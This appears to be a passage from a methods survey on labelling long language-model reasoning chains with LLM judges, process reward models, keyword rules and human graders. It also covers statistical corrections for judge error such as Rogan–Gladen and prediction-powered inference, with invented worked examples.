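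Combining step scores into one grade for the whole chain can make the grade depend on length again. Researchers usually take the lowest score or multiply the scores together, according to *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026). If every step scores 0.99, the product is 0.82 after 20 steps, 0.37 after 100 and 0.01 after 463. The lowest score also tends to fall as steps are added, because each step is another chance for an unusually low score. A fixed threshold will therefore reject long chains more often, even if their steps are just as good. Researchers can avoid this by using the step scores directly, or by using human labels to set a threshold for each length bin.

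*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that these models also miss errors, often giving high scores to steps that are plausible but wrong. Part of the cause is that the training data contains many more correct steps than incorrect ones, since even a failed solution usually has many correct steps before its first serious error. The bias also affects newer models that write out their reasoning before giving a score.

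A model that reasons about each step can also contradict its earlier findings. In tests for *GPRM*, a model that didn't receive its earlier judgments missed the first error in 29.7% of cases. In another 45.1%, it found the error but made later judgments that were inconsistent with that finding. Passing on the earlier judgments reduced the second kind of failure to 35.5%. *GPRM* also has the model look back at earlier steps, look ahead to later ones, check the step itself and compare it with the problem. Looking ahead should help with the detours described above, and is possible whenever the chain is already complete. However, if the model wrongly rejects step 10, passing on that judgment may lead it to reject every step that builds on step 10.

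Training a model to grade reasoning seems to work better than only prompting it to. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a reward model without human step labels and compares it with an ordinary judge that uses the same base model and prompt. The trained model was better at finding the first error on ProcessBench, and its advantage was larger on more complex reasoning. Complex problems also tend to produce long chains, but the comparison doesn't vary length separately from complexity.

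### Giving the judge a reference answer

Chen and colleagues tested each judge with and without a reference answer on the VerifyBench part of LongJudgeBench, where the judge decides whether a response's final answer is correct. They also tried adding marking criteria. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Judge | No help | Reference answer | Reference answer and criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 79.8 | 79.4 |
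| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 45.9 | 73.4 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 49.7 | 78.8 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 53.2 | 82.9 | 81.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 57.9 | 84.8 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.8 | 89.2 | 81.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 61.7 | 82.3 | 75.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9 | 82.3 | 81.3 |
| Mean | 54.9 | 81.7 | 78.4 |

The reference answer made much more difference than the choice of judge. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest judge without help, came within three points of GPT-5.2 once both had the answer. Giving judges criteria as well as the reference answer lowered accuracy for every judge, and criteria alone left mean accuracy almost unchanged at 54.7%.

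Chen and colleagues compared response lengths only when the judge had no reference answer, so their results don't show whether accuracy still falls with length when the judge has one. A researcher can often avoid the question by using a program to extract the final answer and showing the judge only that answer.

A reference answer is less useful for finding faulty steps, because it doesn't show where a chain went wrong. If the chain reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the reference answer may even make the judge less likely to flag the faulty steps. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* does use a reference answer to locate errors. It gives GLM-4.7 the correct answer and the chain, split into numbered segments, and asks for the earliest serious mistake that restricts the reasoning after it. Because the numbers are printed, the judge doesn't have to count segments. But the prompt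 demands exactly one such mistake, so the judge has to choose something even if it finds no clear error. It would be better to let it answer "none found".

A full reference solution gives the judge intermediate results to compare with the chain, but the judge may then reject a valid argument that takes a different route. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, requires its human graders to give full credit to any complete proof, whether or not it follows the reference. A judge's instructions should include the same rule.

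When the answer is known, testing for the first answer step doesn't require labels from a judge. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* cuts a chain off after successive steps and tests whether the part so far is enough to produce the answer. In chains of more than 30 steps, it tests only a sample of cut-off points, which can place the step too late by up to about 3% of the chain's length, or up to 16 steps in a chain of 463. The test also measures something slightly different from the first answer step, because a model may be able to give the answer before the chain states it.

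### Structured grading instructions

Telling a judge to think before grading doesn't necessarily help. *Rethinking LLM Judges*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tested five models on two sets of competition mathematics with human grades. Letting the judge reason freely often made its grades less consistent and didn't significantly improve them. Reasoning in a prescribed structure often brought its grades closer to the human ones, especially for reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. The most reliable method, a single prompt that told the judge to compare the solution with a reference answer, ranked in the top three for all five models and first for three. More elaborate procedures, including debates between judges, did worse than simpler ones.

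*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) gives an example of structured grading instructions, which an automated system developed through repeated revision. The judge first lists the steps that a proof must contain, then checks whether the text proves each one, and then converts the result into points. A complete proof gets 7 points, a proof with one minor gap 6, substantial progress 1, and anything less 0. A later revision added instructions to credit valid proofs that differ from the reference and to fail proofs with a fatal gap, apparently because the first version was too strict in some cases and too lenient in others.

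The wording of marking schemes and grading prompts can matter a great deal. When Dekoninck and colleagues graded solutions to the 2026 US olympiad, minor phrasing problems in the marking schemes often misled the judges and were a major source of disagreement with human graders. They rewrote most of the schemes by hand. *QED-Nano* (2026) compared five grading prompts on 438 human-graded solutions to 22 problems. Its chosen judge, GPT-OSS-20B, did best when instructed to follow the marking scheme strictly and reject solutions that depart from it. This rule suits a detailed scheme, but it could penalise a valid but unusual argument.

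*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) allows for different routes to a solution by grouping the reference solutions by approach and writing a marking scheme for each. In its test on 90 human-graded proofs, averaging five runs of a small Nemotron model raised the correlation with the human grades from 0.56 for a single run to 0.73. Combining that average with the grades of two Gemini models raised the correlation above 0.8. This improvement doesn't necessarily conflict with the poor results for debates, because here the judges work separately and only their scores are combined.

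Using several judges needn't cost much. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) finds that the best cheap open-weight judges match leading models on pass-or-fail decisions at 1% to 10% of the cost. Requiring a unanimous vote improved precision, and a majority vote improved recall. Dekoninck and colleagues found that judges graded too generously, so they used the lowest of three judges' scores when all three were within one point of each other. But combining judges won't catch errors late in long chains if every judge overlooks them.

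Most of this evidence comes from solutions written for a reader. Reasoning chains also contain abandoned attempts and mistakes that the generator later corrects. The judge's instructions therefore need to specify whether these count as errors, or the judge may grade them inconsistently.

### Judges trained for the task

Training the judge is a more lasting remedy if enough labelled examples exist. Domhan and Zhu fine-tuned GPT-4o on 43,307 translation examples at the same three lengths. The fine-tuned model found a more consistent number of errors across lengths and ranked translation systems well even on long inputs, although only 1,305 of the training examples (3%) were at the longest length. The improvement extended to language pairs that weren't in the training data. Domhan and Zhu prefer a trained judge, when one is available, to asking about one sentence at a time, partly because a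 trained judge can detect a missing sentence.

Zhao and colleagues built Judge-R1 to grade long material in medicine, law and academic peer review. It is trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and it searches for evidence over several rounds before it decides. Judge-R1 consistently did better than judges that answered in a single turn. This comparison doesn't show how much the training and the searches each contribute, or whether the method would find errors in mathematical reasoning, where there may be no outside evidence to look up.

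For proofs, the main obstacle is the shortage of expert grades. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, address this by having a language model add mistakes to a correct solution, meant to lower its grade to a target score. The model then criticises and revises its work. Experts graded a sample of 50 of these proofs, and the intended grade was within one point of theirs, on a scale of 0 to 7, in 83% of comparisons. Fine-tuning judges on such proofs brought their grades closer to those of experts.

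People were still more reliable graders than models. Two experts who graded 48 hand-made flawed solutions to six olympiad problems had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76 between their grades, a measure of agreement that penalises large differences more than small ones. Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models, and none agreed with the human grades as closely. They also propose a training-free method in which a model argues for each possible grade and then rates the arguments, returning most often to the grades that look promising. Its kappa was 26.4% higher than that of ProofGrader, an earlier grading system.

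Both the training and the repeated rating improve the overall grade, which helps rank solutions but doesn't identify every faulty step. Researchers could also use planted errors to train judges on long reasoning chains. The training set would need similar errors at every length, and the test set should include natural errors, in case the judge has only learned to recognise artificial ones.

### Keyword rules

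For reflections, a word search like the one in *ConCISE* can sometimes replace the judge. It takes almost no compute and applies the same rule at step 400 as at step 4. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) uses a similar list of words, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and starts a new segment wherever a paragraph opens with one of them.

A word search misses reflections that contain no signal word, such as "wait", and can flag ordinary text, such as a problem about waiting times. Using it to compare generators is even riskier, because one that writes "wait" before every check will seem to reflect more than one that simply repeats the calculation. Training can create the same problem by teaching a model to drop the word while still doing the check. A researcher should therefore measure the word search's precision and recall for each generator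 and at each length.

Keywords are also a poor guide to what a reflection does. Lee and colleagues distinguish checks of a recent step, which occurred 19.1 times per chain on average, from checks of a complete answer, which occurred 6.1 times. A word search would mix the two, although only the second kind shows how much a model rechecks an answer it has already reached.

### Human labels for the longest chains

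If only a few chains are too long for the judge, people can label them, as Qiao and colleagues did when preparing training data. Labeling an average chain for DeltaBench cost $15. If cost is proportional to length, a chain of 13,574 tokens would cost about $46, and 300 of them about $14,000. Specialist material needs more expensive labelers. For *QEDBENCH*, 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading proofs, with two experts per problem where possible and a third to settle disagreements.

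If the judge labels short chains and people label long ones, a difference between the two labelling methods can look like an effect of length. For example, if people mark 20% more reflections than the judge does in the same text, reflections will seem to become more common just above the length limit. Having people label some of the short chains as well shows how large the difference is.

### Choosing a method for each task

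The table suggests where to start for each labelling task. Every method still needs testing against human labels in each length bin.

| Labelling task | Method to try first | What the judge should see | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is right | A program, or a judge with a reference answer | The final answer and the reference | A wrong answer key |
| First answer step | Search for the known answer, then have a judge confirm it | The chain up to the candidate step | The answer appears by chance or in another form |
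| Rough count of reflections | Keyword rule | No judge needed | Generators use different words |
| Every step of each reflection | Segments that overlap slightly | One segment and the text just before it | A boundary splits a reflection |
| Function of each sentence | Full chain, one part per request | The whole chain | Cost |
| Calculation slips | Segments | The problem and one segment | A wrong value carried over from earlier |
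| First faulty step | Full chain, one part per request, with a process reward model as a second opinion | The whole chain, or the step and its premises | Missed premises, and detours mistaken for errors |
| Errors that led to a wrong answer | Full chain with a reference solution, and people for the longest chains | The whole chain and the reference solution | A valid alternative route |
| Missing cases | A separate request about what is missing, checked by people | The problem and the whole chain | Judges and people both overlook the gap |
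| Overall grade for a proof | Structured instructions, with scores from several judges | The proof, a reference solution and a marking scheme | Errors that all the judges share |

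## Correcting results for the judge's errors

Even a well-designed grading method mislabels some chains. A researcher who wants a rate or an average, such as the share of chains that contain an error, can correct for this without dropping any chains. The judge labels every chain, people label a sample from each length group, and the researcher uses the human labels to adjust the judge's figure.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

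Medical researchers have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). As Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, it follows from counting where the positive results come from. Some of a judge's flags are on faulty chains and the rest are on sound ones:

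observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this invented case, the judge does worse on long chains, so the researcher corrects each length group separately.

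| | Short chains | Long chains | All chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the dataset | 68% | 32% | 100% |
| Flagged by the judge | 20% | 30% | 23.2% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.60 | |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.90 | |
| Corrected rate | 17.6% | 40.0% | 24.8% |

The corrected figure is 0.15 / 0.85 = 17.6% for short chains and 0.20 / 0.50 = 40% for long chains. Weighting these by each group's share of the dataset gives 24.8% overall. Dropping the long chains would have given 17.6%.

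The uncorrected figure of 23.2% is close to the true rate only because the errors for short and long chains partly cancel. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply the correction to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They show that the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), and too low when it is above. That threshold is 33% for the short chains and 20% for the long ones, so the judge overstates the rate in short chains and understates it in long ones. As a result, the uncorrected gap between short and long chains is 10 points, while the real gap is 22.

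### Why one error rate for all lengths can mislead

A researcher might measure sensitivity and specificity once and apply them to the whole dataset. Whether this works depends on which chains people labelled.

| Chains used to measure the error rates | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample of the whole dataset | 0.745 | 0.937 | 24.8% |
| Equal numbers of short and long, faulty and sound | 0.75 | 0.925 | 23.3% |
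| Short chains only | 0.90 | 0.95 | 21.4% |

A random sample gives the right overall rate because it contains the same mix of chains as the dataset. A sample balanced by length is good for measuring the judge at each length, but pooling all its lengths together here leaves the result almost uncorrected. Correcting with error rates from short chains alone makes the estimate worse than not correcting it.

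Even the error rates from the random sample give wrong results when the researcher applies them to a different mix of lengths. Correcting with them gives 20.1% for the short chains and 34.8% for the long ones. Suppose a new method shortens reasoning, so that only 10% of its chains are long, while the rates within each length group stay the same. Its true overall rate is 19.9%, an improvement of 4.9 points, but correcting with the pooled error rates gives 21.6%, an improvement of only 3.2 points.

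Edwards and colleagues recommend using separate error rates for different groups wherever the rates differ. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest doing this for short and long responses, but leave it for future work.

### Prediction-powered inference

A more recent method doesn't need sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, often shortened to PPI, for any study with many machine predictions and few trusted measurements. For a judge, the steps are:

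1. The judge labels every chain, and the researcher takes the average.
2. People label a random sample.
3. For each chain in the sample, the researcher subtracts the judge's label from the human one, counting a flag as 1 and no flag as 0.
4. The researcher adds the average difference to the judge's overall average.

Suppose people label 200 of the long chains and find 86 faulty, or 43%. The judge flags 66 of the same 200, or 33%, which is 10 points lower. Across all the long chains the judge flags 30%, and adding the 10 points gives a PPI estimate of 40%. This is lower than the 43% from human labels alone because the judge flagged a larger share of the sample than of the whole group, which suggests that the sample had a higher share of faulty chains.

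If people label n chains and N others have only the judge's label, the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of the differences / n + variance of the judge's labels / N)

With human labels alone, the term under the root is the variance of those labels divided by n. When N is large, PPI therefore gives a narrower interval if the human–judge differences vary less than the human labels. In the invented case, using the differences instead of the labels lowers the variance from 0.145 to 0.058 for short chains, but only from 0.24 to 0.21 for long ones. If the judge flagged 30% of the long chains at random, the variance of the differences would rise to 0.45, and the researcher would get a narrower interval by ignoring the judge.

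*PPI++* (2023) reduces this risk by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on all chains − judge's average on the sample)

Ordinary PPI uses λ = 1, and λ = 0 leaves only the human labels. The researcher estimates the λ that gives the narrowest interval, which is close to zero when the judge's labels are poor predictors of the human ones. For the long chains, λ is about 0.57, which changes the estimate from the sample above to 41.3%. In a test on deforestation data with few unlabelled cases, ordinary PPI did worse than human labels alone, while *PPI++* did better than both.

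PPI also works for numerical judgments, such as counts. If a judge counts an average of 9 reflection steps per long chain, and people count an average of 2.5 more per chain than the judge on a random sample, the corrected average is 11.5. The Rogan–Gladen formula applies only to yes-or-no labels, but Lee, Zeng and colleagues extend it to several categories. Their version requires many more human labels because it needs an error rate for every pair of categories.

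### How much the judge helps

The next table applies each method to the invented case, assuming 10,000 chains and human labels on 200 random chains from each length group. It shows the approximate 95% margin of error in percentage points.

| Method | Short chains | Long chains | All chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±5.3 | ±6.8 | ±4.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±4.0 | ±11.2 | ±4.5 |
| PPI | ±3.5 | ±6.5 | ±3.2 |
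| *PPI++* | ±3.2 | ±5.8 | ±2.9 |

For long chains, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a much less precise estimate than ignoring the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also show that, for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be if the labelled chains are a random sample.

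The raw figure has the narrowest interval, 22.4% to 24.0%, but that interval excludes the true rate of 24.8%. Judging more chains would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against running significance tests on raw judge scores for a similar reason. In simulations with numeric scores, the risk of a false finding was often greatest when the judge's agreement with people was "almost perfect".

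Arawjo also suggests, as a rule of thumb, using PPI only when the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones is at least 0.4. Below 0.2, the judge is too poor to use. In the invented case, the squared correlation is 0.66 for short chains and 0.29 for long ones. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels, though more would be better.

Tests on real judges suggest the savings can be small. Chen, Lu and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged three sets of 414 to 494 comparisons, with human votes revealed for 10% of them. Sensitivity and specificity added up to between 1.14 and 1.46, where guessing gives 1 and a perfect judge gives 2. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with PPI, and 27 to 30 with PPI++. The usual formula gives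 intervals about 24 to 26 points wide for the human votes alone, so these judges don't appear to have saved any labelling.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven judges on other Chatbot Arena comparisons, and none made the Rogan–Gladen estimate more precise than human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough to improve on human labels. Their formula implies that if sensitivity and specificity are equal and below about 85%, the correction cannot be more precise than human labels alone, whatever the true rate.

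### Dividing the labels between length groups

*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) divides the data into groups, applies PPI within each, and weights the results by group size. This helps most when the judge's bias or reliability differs between groups, as it may between short and long chains. On a set of summaries grouped by the judge's score rather than by length, 300 human ratings combined with the judge's scores gave about the same precision as 600 human ratings alone.

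They also work out how to divide a fixed number of labels between groups. Each group's share should be proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the human–judge differences within the group. For 400 labels in the invented case, that means about 211 short chains and 189 long ones, although long chains make up only a third of the dataset. In practice the researcher has to estimate the standard deviations first, for example from a pilot.

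A simpler design may work just as well. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, divided items into groups by judge score, had people label the same proportion of each group, and averaged the human labels, weighting each group by its size. With ten groups, adding the best correction they tried reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5% in the main tests.

A researcher could divide the reasoning chains in each length group into flagged and unflagged chains. A sample of 200 long chains would then include 60 flagged and 140 unflagged ones. If people find 48 of the flagged chains and 32 of the unflagged chains faulty, the estimate is 0.3 × 48/60 + 0.7 × 32/140 = 40%. In the invented case, this is about as precise as *PPI++*, and the researcher doesn't have to estimate λ.

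The choice of correction also depends on how the labelled sample was drawn. PPI needs a random sample from each group, or weights that make up for uneven sampling. Rogan–Gladen still works if the researcher deliberately includes extra faulty chains, as long as the judge is as likely to catch those chains as the other faulty ones. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compared Rogan–Gladen with a method that learns which human label to expect from each judge score. The learned method's intervals were nine times narrower, but its estimates were off by 14 points when the labelled sample had too few or too many positive cases. Rogan–Gladen's average error stayed below one point.

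### Comparing models

Error rates that differ between generators, as in Zhou and colleagues' tests, can distort a comparison even after correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used Mistral Large as the judge to compare the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

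| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 (−17 to −8) | −4.6 (−8 to −2) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49 to −19) | −8.9 (−16 to −3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−64 to +53) | −3.7 (−18 to +8) |
| *PPI++*, separate samples | +14.9 (+6 to +24) | −0.9 (−8 to +6) |

In biology, the judge was little better than guessing on Gemma's answers but much better on Qwen's. Correcting with the same error rates for both models made an already wrong result much worse, and the interval excluded the true value. Using separate rates removed most of the bias but left an interval too wide to be useful. *PPI++* put the right model ahead, but by too much.

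In mathematics, the judge's quality didn't differ clearly between the models, yet correcting with shared error rates still gave Qwen a false lead. Finding no clear difference in error rates is therefore not enough to justify sharing them. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals. A study that compares two methods in two length groups would need four labelled samples. With 200 chains in each, that is 800 labels, which would cost about $12,000 at DeltaBench's average price.

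### Weak judges and small samples

The denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. When J is 0.5, as it is for the long chains, an error of one point in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by two points. When J is 0.1, the same error moves the corrected rate by ten points. When J is zero, the judge flags faulty and sound chains equally often, so its flags contain no information about the true rate.

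The correction can also give impossible answers. A judge with a specificity of 0.95 should flag about 5% of chains even if none is faulty. If it flags only 3%, the corrected rate is negative. This can happen by chance, or because the judge's error rates were measured on chains unlike those in the dataset. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which studies invented items in product recommendations, one estimate of specificity was based on only three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it were negative.

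Even with a good test, a corrected rate can be imprecise if the test's error rates were measured on a small sample. Edwards and colleagues corrected an HIV rate of 5.3% among 225 pregnant women to 2.4%. The test had a sensitivity of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.97, but the standard error of the corrected rate was 3.7 points, larger than the rate itself. Most of that uncertainty came from specificity, which earlier researchers had measured on only 32 uninfected people. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) point out in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that researchers often treat these error rates as exact, which makes the interval too narrow.

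*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to include this uncertainty. A judge decided whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar, with a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. The researchers resampled whole papers, drew new values for sensitivity and specificity, and recalculated the corrected rate, repeating this 10,000 times. They set negative corrected rates to zero. For reasoning chains, a researcher would resample whole problems and draw new error rates for each length group.

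An interval that accounts for the judge's errors may be too wide to show which of two conditions is better. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two conditions separately and estimated a difference between −14.6 and +19.7 points. More labels would narrow that range, but they wouldn't show that error rates measured on one set of responses apply to another.

### What the corrections can't repair

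If people overlook errors in long chains, the corrected rate will be too low there as well.

The corrections also don't change any individual label. Among the 3,200 long chains in the invented case, the judge flags 960, of which 768 are faulty and 192 are sound. It misses another 512 faulty chains. The correction recovers the total of 1,280 faulty chains but can't identify the ones the judge missed. A researcher who needs to remove faulty chains from training data, or to study particular errors, still needs a better judge or human labels.
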